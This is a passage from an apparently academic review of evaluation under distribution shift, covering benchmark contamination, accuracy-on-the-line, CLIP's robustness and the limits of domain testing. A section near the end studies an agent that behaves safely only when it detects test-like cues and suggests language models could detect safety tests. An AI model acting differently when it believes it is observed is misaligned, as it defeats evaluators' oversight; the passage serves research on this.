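Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. Accuracy on natural images rose slightly, so the filtered dataset was not simply worse training material. The relative loss in accuracy on renditions was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would make up for missing drawings, at least up to that size. Photographs helped a little, since a model trained on many of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

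Whether ImageNet-Sketch is a fair test of CLIP therefore depends on the claim. CLIP's high score on drawings is relevant to a company that wants to classify drawings, even though the model trained on other drawings. But the score is little evidence that CLIP can handle styles absent from its training data, because it is close to an ordinary held-out result. One response is to make new tests, such as *LAION-C* (2025), an out-of-distribution benchmark intended for vision models trained on web-scale data.

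### Reworded test questions in language-model data

The same question is harder to settle for language models, because most developers don't publish their training data. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tested two families of models on several shifted test sets but could not establish whether those sets were in the models' pretraining data. The detection methods it tried were mostly inconclusive. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) notes that attempts to infer from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data often do no better than guessing, which is a reason to experiment on models whose training data is public.

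Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, test whether a model was trained on a dataset by putting some of its examples in the prompt and measuring how the model's confidence on other examples changes. Confidence usually rises if the dataset is new to the model, but it can fall if the model memorised the dataset, because the examples in the prompt disrupt its recall. The method clearly separated datasets that models had trained on from those they had not.

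Developers try to delete benchmark questions from their training data, usually by searching for matching text, but this misses questions that ask for the same thing in other words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for these semantic duplicates in the public training data of the language model Olmo 3. They searched 1% of its pretraining data and all the data from its later training, and had another language model judge the closest matches. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of harder competition tasks. Standard filters combined would have removed only 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates and 11% of the CodeForces ones.

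The MBPP finding is the more reliable of the two because about 40% of a sample of close matches were duplicates, far more than the judge's errors could explain. In a manual check, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that were not duplicates. With hundreds of candidates per problem, even a small error rate can produce a false match for many problems, though a second model rechecked the accepted pairs, which reduces the risk.

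Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of a benchmark's questions, then tested it on the other half and on a related benchmark to measure the effect on scores.

| Benchmark | Other half, before → after | Related benchmark, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0% → 86.2% | 28.3% → 29.3% |
| MBPP (programming) | 46.4% → 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |
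| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles, paraphrased) | 36.9% → 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |

The MuSR result shows that setting aside half of a benchmark does not make that half unseen, because a model can train on data from the same distribution without seeing the questions themselves. A second experiment mixed the duplicates into ordinary training data at a rate estimated from MBPP, with four for each duplicated question per 10,000 examples. In three small models, accuracy on the other half of MuSR was still 10 to 11 points higher than without duplicates. *DVD* (2026) likewise found that training on variants of test questions, without any exact copies, significantly inflates benchmark accuracy.

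Spiesberger and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that such gains mostly do not carry over to related benchmarks. The programming gains, however, did carry over. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the benchmark they paired with MuSR, so that benchmark may have been too hard to show any improvement. The ZebraLogic results do not test the conclusion, because the duplicates produced no gain on ZebraLogic.

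They also discuss the more basic objection that developers may no longer need models to generalise to unfamiliar tasks if they can put all common tasks into the training data. A model trained on thousands of similar programming problems is useful to anyone who has another one. This is a good reply to the charge that contaminated scores are worthless, but the scores then reflect performance on the kinds of task that the training data cover. A user with an unusual task needs to know whether the training data cover it.

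### How repeated use spoils a shifted test set

A shifted test set that researchers consult repeatedly becomes another development set, just as an ordinary one can, so one remedy is to keep test sets in reserve and use them rarely. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited each method to 20 choices of settings when they used the test domain to select among them. They also suggest adding random noise to reported accuracies, a technique from privacy research that makes it safer to reuse validation data.

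Reuse causes two problems, and these measures address one better than the other. One problem is that researchers can fit a model to the particular examples in the test set. If 20 models are all 70% accurate and their errors are independent, the best score among them on 1,000 examples will be about 72.7% by chance. Researchers can detect this by testing on a fresh sample from the same distribution, and so far they have found little such overfitting in ordinary held-out testing.

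But researchers can also fit a method to the shifted distribution itself, as they did with VQA-CP, and a fresh sample from that distribution would not reveal this. The random program would score 83% again on new questions with the same reversal. Adding noise to the reported scores would not help much either, because noise hides the influence of single examples, while the reversal affects the whole test.

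Only a test set with a different shift can expose this second kind of overfitting. Teney and colleagues recommend using benchmarks with several types and degrees of shift, and reporting held-out and shifted accuracy for the same trained model. For language models, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend continually refreshed benchmarks. They also recommend pairing each main benchmark with a related one on which the model scores well above chance. Even with separate validation domains, such as those in WILDS, published test scores influence which methods researchers try next.

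Each reserved test set supports only a few unbiased checks. If a model fails, its developers will want to know why, and once they have studied the failures and changed the model, they need a different set to test whether the change helps in general. A team with three reserved sets can repeat this process about three times. The used sets remain good development data, but replacing them means finding new domains and labelling new examples. For a model trained on the web, the new examples also have to stay offline, and even then the training data may contain the same problems worded differently.

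## Predicting accuracy on one distribution from another

Even a test set that nobody has tuned on is rarely a sample from the target distribution. Its scores can still be informative if they are related to accuracy on the target. Accuracy might be about the same on both, so that a model with 90% on the test also gets about 90% on the target. If the accuracies differ, the ranking of models might still be the same, so that the best model on the test is also the best on the target. Or the accuracies might differ in a regular enough way to calculate one from the other.

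A model's accuracy often differs even between very similar datasets, as it did between the original ImageNet test set and the re-collected one. But the ranking of the models largely stayed the same, and plotting their new accuracies against their old ones gave almost exactly a straight line.

### A line through many models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely this regularity holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and scored them on both held-out data and data from a shifted distribution. They plotted each model as a point, with held-out accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy under the shift on the vertical axis.

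The points follow a straight line much more closely after a change of scale. A rise in accuracy from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while a rise from 50% to 51% hardly reduces them, so a percentage point means more near the top. The probit scale allows for this. It replaces each accuracy with the position on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Writing Φ⁻¹ for this conversion, the line is

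$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy under shift}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{held-out accuracy}) + b$$

In one of Miller and colleagues' simulations, *a* is 0.7 and *b* is almost zero. A model with 90% held-out accuracy has a probit value of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 81.5% on the other distribution.

| Held-out accuracy | Probit value | Times 0.7 | Predicted accuracy under shift |
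|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 72.2% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.90 | 81.5% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.15 | 87.5% |

The next table shows how well such lines fit real data. R² is the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a re-collected version, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to the re-collected test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) to later years, worst region | 0.984 |
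| Camera traps (iWildCam) to new cameras, pretrained networks | 0.881 |
| Camera traps to new cameras, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with random noise | 0.44 |

On most of these datasets, enlarging a network, training it for longer or giving it more data from the source only moved it along the line. The R² values are high partly because the models range from very weak to very strong, so they are less helpful for choosing between two good models a point apart.

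For the Camelyon17 tumour data, plotting models' accuracy at the new hospital against their held-out accuracy showed no clear line. Models with 95% held-out accuracy ranged from about 50% at the new hospital, the level expected from guessing, to 95%.

A simplified model explains why lines might appear. Suppose the inputs of two classes form two round clouds in a high-dimensional space, and a linear classifier separates them. Its accuracy on the probit scale is the distance from a cloud's centre to the classifier's boundary, divided by the cloud's spread. Let the shift multiply the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also displace the centres in a random direction. The first two changes multiply every classifier's probit value by α/γ, which is the slope of the line. The displacement barely changes the probit values, because in so many dimensions a random direction is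 almost perpendicular to the one direction the classifier uses.

This explanation holds only if the displacement is unrelated to what the classifiers have learned and the clouds keep their shape. The first condition failed between hospitals 1 and 2, because the change affected the one feature that classifier A uses. Miller and colleagues tested the second by giving the random noise the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

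Fitting a line requires labelled examples from the shifted distribution, and anyone who has those can test a model on them directly. The line is useful mainly for predicting how later models will do, if they follow it too.

### Effective robustness

The line also gives researchers a way to judge training methods. A method that raises accuracy under a shift may simply have produced a better model overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measure *effective robustness*, which is accuracy under the shift above what the line predicts from ordinary held-out accuracy:

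$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁ is held-out accuracy, acc₂ is accuracy under the shift, and β is the value of acc₂ predicted by a line fitted to standard models. Taori and colleagues imagine one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The line from the simulation predicts 72.2% and 81.5%, so the first model has an effective robustness of +2.8 points and the second −5.5. The second is still a point more accurate under the shift, so a developer who only wants the best model for the shifted data should choose it.

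The study tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 86 were trained or designed to be robust, for example to noise or to tiny changes chosen to cause errors. Most of the robustness methods provided no effective robustness on natural shifts, which use unmodified images, and robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. On neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist tiny changes were on average 6.7 points more accurate than the line predicted, but 8.5 points less accurate than the same kind of network with ordinary training.

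Larger and more varied training data was the main exception, but the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 was 2.1 points above the line, while one trained on 300 million images from Google was 0.2 points below it.

### Why CLIP lies above the line

CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, was the first to score far above the line. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, tested it on seven natural shifts without training it on ImageNet. CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

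Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose on the re-collected ImageNet test set but fell on most of the other shifted test sets, including by 4.7 points on artistic renditions and 3.8 on ObjectNet. The extra accuracy was therefore largely specific to photographs like ImageNet's.

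This also affects how to read CLIP's effective robustness. For a standard model, ImageNet accuracy is a held-out score from its training distribution. CLIP was trained on web data, so ImageNet is already a shift for it, and its drop looks unusually small when compared with that of models trained on ImageNet. Miller and colleagues saw a similar effect when they applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 without further training. The gap between the original and re-collected images was smaller for these models than for models trained on CIFAR-10, but they still did somewhat worse on the re-collected images, which suggests that those images are also harder.

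CLIP differs from ordinary ImageNet models in the number and variety of its images, its use of captions, and its training objective. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to separate the effects of these differences. They recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained one model on the captions and another on the usual class labels. Both fell roughly on the line for ImageNet models, so captions alone did not add robustness. They also took 15 million captioned Flickr photographs and used the captions only to search for class names. A network trained this way, without a language model, performed about as well as one trained by CLIP's method.

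Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images. The number of images is an unlikely cause, since earlier experiments had shown that adding more from the same distribution only moves a model along the line. Captions help indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied images that nobody has sorted into classes. The best caption-trained model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, compared with CLIP's 76%, so the conclusion relies on the pattern continuing at higher accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. But two other results also point to the training images. CLIP's accuracy on drawings fell sharply when Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed drawings from its training data. And CLIP got only 88% of handwritten digits right, less than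 a simple classifier working on raw pixels, when its training data contained almost no similar images.

### Rankings

Hardt argues that rankings, rather than accuracy figures, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. He holds that rankings replicate surprisingly well across datasets, while accuracies do not replicate even between similar ones. His best evidence is ImageNot, a dataset with as many images and classes as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. Its creators chose images from a noisy web crawl using only the surrounding text. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, popular network designs ranked exactly the same on ImageNot as on ImageNet, and each design improved on its predecessors by a similar relative amount on both.

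The researchers trained every design from scratch on ImageNot, so the result shows that a better *design* on one dataset is a better design on another. A hospital buying a model needs to know whether a *finished model* from hospital 1 will keep its rank at hospital 2, which this experiment didn't test. Miller and colleagues' lines are more relevant to that question because they come from testing the same finished models on both distributions. Even if the ranking were perfectly stable, the hospital still wouldn't know whether the best model is good enough to use.

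Hardt expects rankings to be less stable for language models. Developers train them on different data, so a worse model may rank higher if its training data contained more material like the test. He suggests fine-tuning all the models on the same task data before comparing them. Popular language-model benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the best ones.

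### When the two accuracies move in opposite directions

The ranking of two classifiers can reverse, as in the scanner-mark example, where classifier A beats B at hospital 1 but loses to B at hospital 2. If engineers trained a series of classifiers that relied more and more on the mark, accuracy would rise at hospital 1 and fall at hospital 2. Features like the mark, which raise accuracy in the source but lower it elsewhere, are called *spurious*.

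Researchers had seldom reported such a pattern in real data, but Teney, Lin and colleagues found it in the Camelyon17 tumour data and in four of five other datasets (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, 2023). For Camelyon17, they retrained the last layer of ten networks that differed only in their random starting point, for one to ten rounds each. In most networks, more rounds raised held-out accuracy slightly but lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The trade-off became much clearer when they trained thousands of extra last layers with a method that pushes each one to use different features.

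Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the pattern because of the models those studies compared. When they kept only the fully trained models and put all ten networks on one plot, the trade-off disappeared. The points formed a vertical band because the models had nearly equal held-out accuracy but widely differing accuracy at the new hospital. A researcher who keeps only the models with the best held-out scores would see the same band, having already discarded the models that do best under the shift.

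Waterbirds is one of the less realistic datasets, consisting of artificial images that deliberately reverse the link between bird and background. But the trade-off also appeared with standard training methods on a dataset of scientific abstracts split by date. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to reverse the relation. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how common reversals are. They suggest that mild shifts tend to give a rising line and more severe ones a falling line, but a developer without labelled target data cannot tell which to expect.

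### Benchmarks with a tight line

A tight rising line may also be a sign that a benchmark does not test whether models rely on spurious features. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a shift reveals this reliance, and shows that the line disappears when those conditions hold. A benchmark with a tight line therefore does not penalise models for relying on spurious features. Most of the leading benchmark datasets examined in the paper had a tight line.

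Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, and the model used the tube as a cue. If patients at a second hospital also have chest tubes, models that use the cue will do well at both hospitals, and their accuracies can fall close to a straight line. The fault appears only in tests on untreated patients. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for events, such as a pandemic, that naturally break links like the one between the tube and the diagnosis.

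The argument is convincing for benchmarks meant to test robustness to spurious features. A tight line may still predict accuracy well in a target where the link between cue and diagnosis also holds. Scattered points do not prove that a benchmark is a good test, since they can also come from a small or unusual test set.

A follow-up study suggests that a single line can hide opposite trends. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and searched the shifted test data for large subsets on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, where −1 is a perfect falling line and 1 a perfect rising one.

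| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on the subset. This is possible because gains on images outside the subset can outweigh losses within it. If a better model loses one point on the 77% of images in the subset and gains ten on the other 23%, its overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points.

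A search designed to find falling lines will tend to find some, so its results need checking. The researchers confirmed the correlations on models they had not used in the search. Randomly chosen subsets still showed the rising line, and the most frequently misclassified examples showed almost no correlation, so the subsets found by the search are not just collections of hard or mislabelled images. It is less clear whether they correspond to recognisable groups. One category of pleural conditions (disorders of the lining of the lungs) was only modestly more common in the X-ray subset (68%) than in the full set (61%).

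Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared question-answering models' results on shifted test sets with shortcuts that earlier research had documented in those models. They found that some test sets gave a far better estimate of the models' reliance on these shortcuts than others.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Developers often have plenty of unlabelled target data, and several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy on it without labelling it. One uses the model's confidence. Suppose the bus-lane model from the first city is right on 88% of held-out images. The developers find the confidence level below which exactly 12% of those images fall, say 0.65. If 29.5% of the second city's images fall below 0.65, they estimate that the model's accuracy there is 70.5%.

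The estimate is correct only if the share of low-confidence images keeps matching the share of errors. Like importance weighting, the method overestimates accuracy if the second city allows taxis in its bus lanes, because the different rule changes neither the images nor the model's confidence. The overestimate is larger for classifier A. If half the scans at both hospitals carry the mark, and A's confidence depends only on the mark, its confidence has the same distribution at both. The method then estimates that A is 90% accurate at hospital 2, where it is right half the time.

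A second method measures how often two models give the same answer, which takes no labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when models' source and target accuracies lie on a line, the rates of agreement between pairs of neural networks do too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Developers can therefore fit the line to agreement rates and use it to predict target accuracy. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of source inputs and 81.5% of target inputs, and another pair on 80% and 72.2%. On the probit scale, these two points give the slope of 0.7 from before, so a model with 95% held-out accuracy should get about 87.5% on the target.

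With this method, developers know not to trust the prediction if the agreement rates don't form a line. This safeguard is only partial, because models can agree on wrong answers. Two classifiers that both use the scanner mark agree on every scan at both hospitals, so their agreement doesn't show that their accuracy has fallen to 50%.

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, ask for a decision rather than a figure: has accuracy fallen by more than a margin that the user can accept? Their filter works in three steps:

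1. On separate labelled source data, the developers train a small model to predict from the classifier's confidence and similar signals whether each of its answers is correct.
2. They apply this correctness model to the test data and to the user's unlabelled data, and average its predictions for each.
3. A statistical test checks whether the user's average is lower by less than the margin. The test starts from the assumption that it is not, so the filter answers "suitable" only if the evidence is strong enough, and otherwise "inconclusive".

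Suppose the margin is 5 points and the estimated accuracy is 88% on the test data and 86% on the user's data. If the sampling error is 2 points, the true fall could be as large as 4 points, which is within the margin, so the classifier passes. With less data and a sampling error of 4 points, the fall could be as large as 6 points, so the result is inconclusive.

Pouget and colleagues ran 29,000 experiments on three WILDS datasets. On the satellite images, the filter detected every fall in accuracy of more than 3 points. This is strong evidence that confidence signals track the errors caused by the changes of year and region in those images. But the statistical test accounts only for random variation in the samples, not for a correctness model that is wrong about the user's data. They state that the correctness model can't be made reliable on that data without assumptions about how the two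 distributions differ. One such assumption is that the user's data come from a subgroup of the source population, such as borrowers with short credit histories. The developers can then check the correctness model on each subgroup in advance.

For other cases, Pouget and colleagues propose regular quality checks and an adjusted margin. If the correctness model is accurate on the test data but overestimates accuracy on the user's data by 3 points, a margin of 5 points will allow a real fall of up to 8. The developers can restore the intended limit by reducing the margin to 2, but they need some labelled examples from the user to learn that the error is 3 points.

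## The argument that these approaches still need a dataset matching the target

Methods for dealing with an unfamiliar setting keep turning out to need data from it. Importance weighting needs images from the second city, a line between two accuracies needs labelled examples from both distributions, and the suitability filter needs some of the user's labels to set its margin correctly. These cases suggest a general argument with three premises:

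1. Cross-domain tests, domain adaptation and distribution-shift benchmarks all score or fit a model on a sample from a distribution that researchers have chosen.
2. The result supports a claim about use only if that distribution matches the deployment distribution or has a known relation to it.
3. In many important cases nobody can sample the deployment distribution beforehand, because it lies in the future, keeps moving or changes in response to the system.

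If all three are true, the approaches only change which dataset has to match the target. For example, a test at hospital 3 replaces the assumption that hospital 2 resembles hospital 1 with the assumption that hospital 2 resembles hospital 3.

The combined argument is a reconstruction, but published work supports each premise. Santurkar and colleagues support the first by stressing the choice of test distribution, and they also say that no single benchmark can be comprehensive. This premise does not cover worst-case evaluation or the synthesis of inputs from a model's internal features, which are meant to work without a sample from the target.

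Freiesleben and Zezulka write the second premise as a rule of logic:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

The measured scores *M*(*F*) of a set of models *F* imply a conclusion *I* only when combined with assumptions *A*. If the conclusion is about more data from the same pool, *A* consists of the three conditions for a valid held-out test. For any other target, *A* must also connect the pool's distribution to the target's.

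On the third premise, *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) points out that in domain generalization nobody has information about the test distribution during training. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, warn that a system can also change its surroundings, so that the data in use become less like the test sample. They use "test data validity" to mean the assumption that accuracy on the test data is a good estimate of accuracy in use. Researchers rarely check this assumption. Of 195 conference papers that evaluated a model, 142 reported no test on a distribution other than the training one.

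### Domains as a sample from a population

One objection to the first premise is that the test domains need not be chosen arbitrarily. Domain generalization can treat them as random draws from a population of domains, such as all the camera traps in a wildlife programme. Sampling then has two steps, first drawing a camera and then drawing photographs from it. A newly installed camera is one more draw from the same population, so ordinary statistics applies to it.

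The camera-trap dataset iWildCam fits this description well because Koh and colleagues split its cameras at random. According to *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021), the dataset uses 243 cameras for training, 32 for validation and 48 for the shifted test set.

But if domains are the things being sampled, the sample size is the number of test domains, however many photographs each one has. If a researcher measures a model's accuracy on each of the 48 cameras and averages the results, Hoeffding's inequality, with *n* = 48 and a risk of 5%, gives a margin of 19.6 points either way. That margin allows for the worst possible variation between cameras. If accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 15 points, the usual margin would be about 4 points.

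Someone who installs one new camera cares about the model's accuracy on that camera rather than its average across cameras. If the new camera is a random draw from the same population as the 48 tested cameras, the worst of the 48 results is a fairly safe lower limit. The new camera is then equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 49 by accuracy, so the chance that the model does worse on it than on every tested camera is about 1 in 49, or 2%.

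With one test domain, the same reasoning gives a chance of 1 in 2. The Camelyon17 tumour data has one test domain, since all 85,054 patches in the shifted test set come from ten slides at one hospital. Koh and colleagues picked that hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, rather than at random. They used another hospital, the fourth, for validation, and the results at the two hospitals differ greatly.

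| Training method | Accuracy at the fourth hospital | Accuracy at the fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| Group DRO | 85.5% | 68.4% |
| IRM | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| CORAL | 86.2% | 59.5% |

The scores for the fourth hospital are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used its data to choose settings and to decide when to stop training. Even so, testing only there would have suggested that the four methods were about equally good. At the fifth hospital, their scores differ by up to 11 points, and CORAL, which tied for first place at the fourth, comes last. Koh and colleagues note that medical researchers regard a test at an independent hospital as the gold standard, and conclude that one such test may not be enough.

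In theoretical work, the number of domains is also a separate requirement from the number of examples. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) proves a guarantee for new domains, given enough training domains and enough examples in each. The number of examples needed per domain depends on the number of domains, because the estimates must be accurate in all of them at once. But extra examples from the same domains cannot make up for too few domains. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) likewise separates the number of domains a learner must observe from the number of data points it needs to do well on those domains.

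*Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* argues that a practical number of source domains is too few to give an informative estimate of the average error over the population. That seems too pessimistic for a programme with hundreds of cameras, but about right for a study with a handful of hospitals.

The objection therefore succeeds where there are many domains and researchers can sample them at random. It does not remove the need for a match, because the population they sample from must include the place where the model will be used. All five Camelyon17 hospitals are in the Netherlands. Even a random sample of fifty Dutch hospitals would support a claim about Kenyan hospitals only if we also assumed that Kenyan slides differ from Dutch ones no more than Dutch slides differ from each other.

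### Failures elsewhere and stable relations

The second premise seems too strict about failures. A failure in any domain can refute a general claim that covers that domain, even if the domain doesn't match the deployment distribution, but it can't refute narrower claims that exclude the domain. For example, classifier A relies on the scanner mark and fails at hospital 2, but it is still the better choice for hospital 1.

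A failure can also be informative about untested places if its cause is known. Hospitals dye tissue before examining it under a microscope, and earlier research cited by Koh and colleagues found that differences in staining account for most of the variation between the Camelyon17 hospitals. On a variant of the dataset, training on images with altered stain colours could close the performance gap between familiar and new hospitals. A developer who knows this can check a few slides from any other hospital to see whether the problem is likely to recur. However, this check covers only the cause that the failure exposed. Koh and colleagues list others that could matter elsewhere, such as older or sicker patients and different frequencies of cancer subtypes.

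The second premise requires that the two distributions either match or have a known relation, so a stable relation between them can satisfy it. Accuracy on one distribution often predicts accuracy on another along a straight line, even though the distributions don't match. But the relation has to be known, and Miller and colleagues found no clear line for Camelyon17. To use a line for a target without labels, a developer has to assume that the target is one of the cases where the line holds.

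That assumption can be much easier to defend than a full match. A team that has seen the same line at twenty camera-trap sites has good reason to expect it at the next site in the programme. But the evidence comes from those twenty sites, so the team still needs a sample of domains that resembles the one where the model will be used.

### Deployments that nobody can sample in advance

The third premise would be false as a general statement about deployment. A hospital that wants to use a classifier on its own patients usually has an archive of scans, and its radiologists can label a few hundred of them. Even a very small sample can help. Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data and tested on the other nine. Average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, although that slide held only about 6% of the hospital's test patches. In such cases the sensible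 response to the argument is to collect the data, for example through local validation.

In other deployments, people react to the system, so no sample from before the launch can represent the conditions after it. When a city installs bus-lane cameras, some drivers learn where they are and change their routes. When a developer blocks one kind of malicious prompt, people who write such prompts try different wording. Language and society also change independently of the system. Hutchinson and colleagues found two papers from 2017 or later that still tested models on a collection of labelled names dating from 2003.

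A third difficulty is that a model can behave differently in tests because the tests look different from use. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a 10-by-10 grid, where some squares contain lava that destroys it. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge to the goal. In use, the lava is just as dangerous, but the guardrails are there only half the time.

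Santos-Grueiro compares two agents. The robust agent avoids the lava whether or not there are guardrails. The conditional agent has the added goal of taking as few steps as possible. It follows the safe path when it detects a high density of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Each agent made 100,000 attempts in each setting.

| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
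| Robust | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Conditional | 0.008% | 48.381% |

In the tests, the conditional agent failed eight times and the robust agent nine times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More layouts of the same kind would not help distinguish them, because both agents behave safely whenever the guardrails are present.

The possible difference in behaviour depends on how well the agent's observations distinguish tests from use. Santos-Grueiro gives this upper limit:

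$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z;R)}$$

*V* is the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any set of actions. *I*(*Z*; *R*) is the mutual information between what the agent observes, *Z*, and the setting it is in, *R*. It measures how much the agent can learn about the setting from what it observes, and is zero when it can learn nothing. Suppose the agent observes only whether there are guardrails, and tests and use are equally likely. The mutual information is then 0.216 in natural units, and the limit on *V* is 0.66, or 66 percentage points. The conditional agent's failure rate differed by 48 points between tests and use. If guardrails were equally common in both settings, the limit would be zero, and the conditional agent would fail as often in tests as in use.

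Santos-Grueiro designed the conditional agent to show this effect, so the example proves that such a failure is possible, not that it is common. An evaluator who suspected the guardrails could remove them from half the test layouts and catch the agent at once. The hard part is knowing which cues to remove. For a language model, Santos-Grueiro suggests, these cues might include the wording of the developer's instructions, the question format or the mix of topics typical of safety tests.

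Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is only one way for this problem to arise. Santos-Grueiro also describes an agent with no second aim that navigates by the guardrails. It could pass the same tests, but it fails when the guardrails are missing. The general cause is a cue that is more common in tests than in use. Simulating the deployment more faithfully addresses that cause directly, but it requires knowing what the deployment looks like.

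### What the impossibility theorems show

Critics can reply that the argument proves too much. If a test is worthless because it depends on an assumption, then so is every inference from data collected in one place to events in another. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, gave this reply a mathematical basis. They considered a learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and three assumptions that might guarantee success:

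- The inputs in the two domains are similar, which means that the divergence in the bound on target error is small.
- Some classifier in the learner's family does well in both domains, so the best joint error λ is small.
- The change is a covariate shift, so any given input has the same correct answer in both domains.

The first two together are sufficient, as earlier work had shown. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that neither of the other pairs is.

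| Assumptions | Do they guarantee success? |
|---|---|
| Similar inputs and a classifier that does well in both domains | Yes |
| Similar inputs and covariate shift | No |
| A classifier that does well in both domains and covariate shift | No |

Similar inputs and covariate shift are not enough, as a small example shows. The inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The source contains the odd numbers, all with the correct answer 0, and the target contains the even numbers. Each classifier in the family has a threshold and answers 1 below it and 0 from it upwards. Two of these classifiers disagree only on a stretch of consecutive numbers, which contains nearly as many odd numbers as even ones, so half the divergence is at most 2 percentage points. Covariate shift also holds, because no number occurs in both domains and so none can have two different answers.

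Suppose the correct answer is either 0 for every even number or 1 for every even number. The learner receives the same data in both cases, as with the two imagined worlds that agree only within the support. Whatever it answers for an even number is right in one case and wrong in the other, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%. Any method is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of the cases.

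Most people would reasonably guess that even numbers have the same answer as their odd neighbours, but this is an extra assumption about the target. It amounts to assuming that λ is small, because one threshold can be perfect in both domains if the even numbers have the answer 0, while no threshold does well in both if they have the answer 1.

The last row of the table is easiest to understand through importance weighting. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is 0 for inputs between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 for all others. All target inputs lie above 0.9. A classifier that answers 1 below a threshold and 0 above it, trained on the source, sets the threshold at 0.7. It gets only the top tenth of the source wrong, but it wrongly answers 0 for the whole target. Importance weighting counts only the source inputs above 0.9, so the threshold moves to 1 and the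 classifier correctly answers 1 for the whole target.

| Correct answer throughout the target | Error without weighting | Error with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

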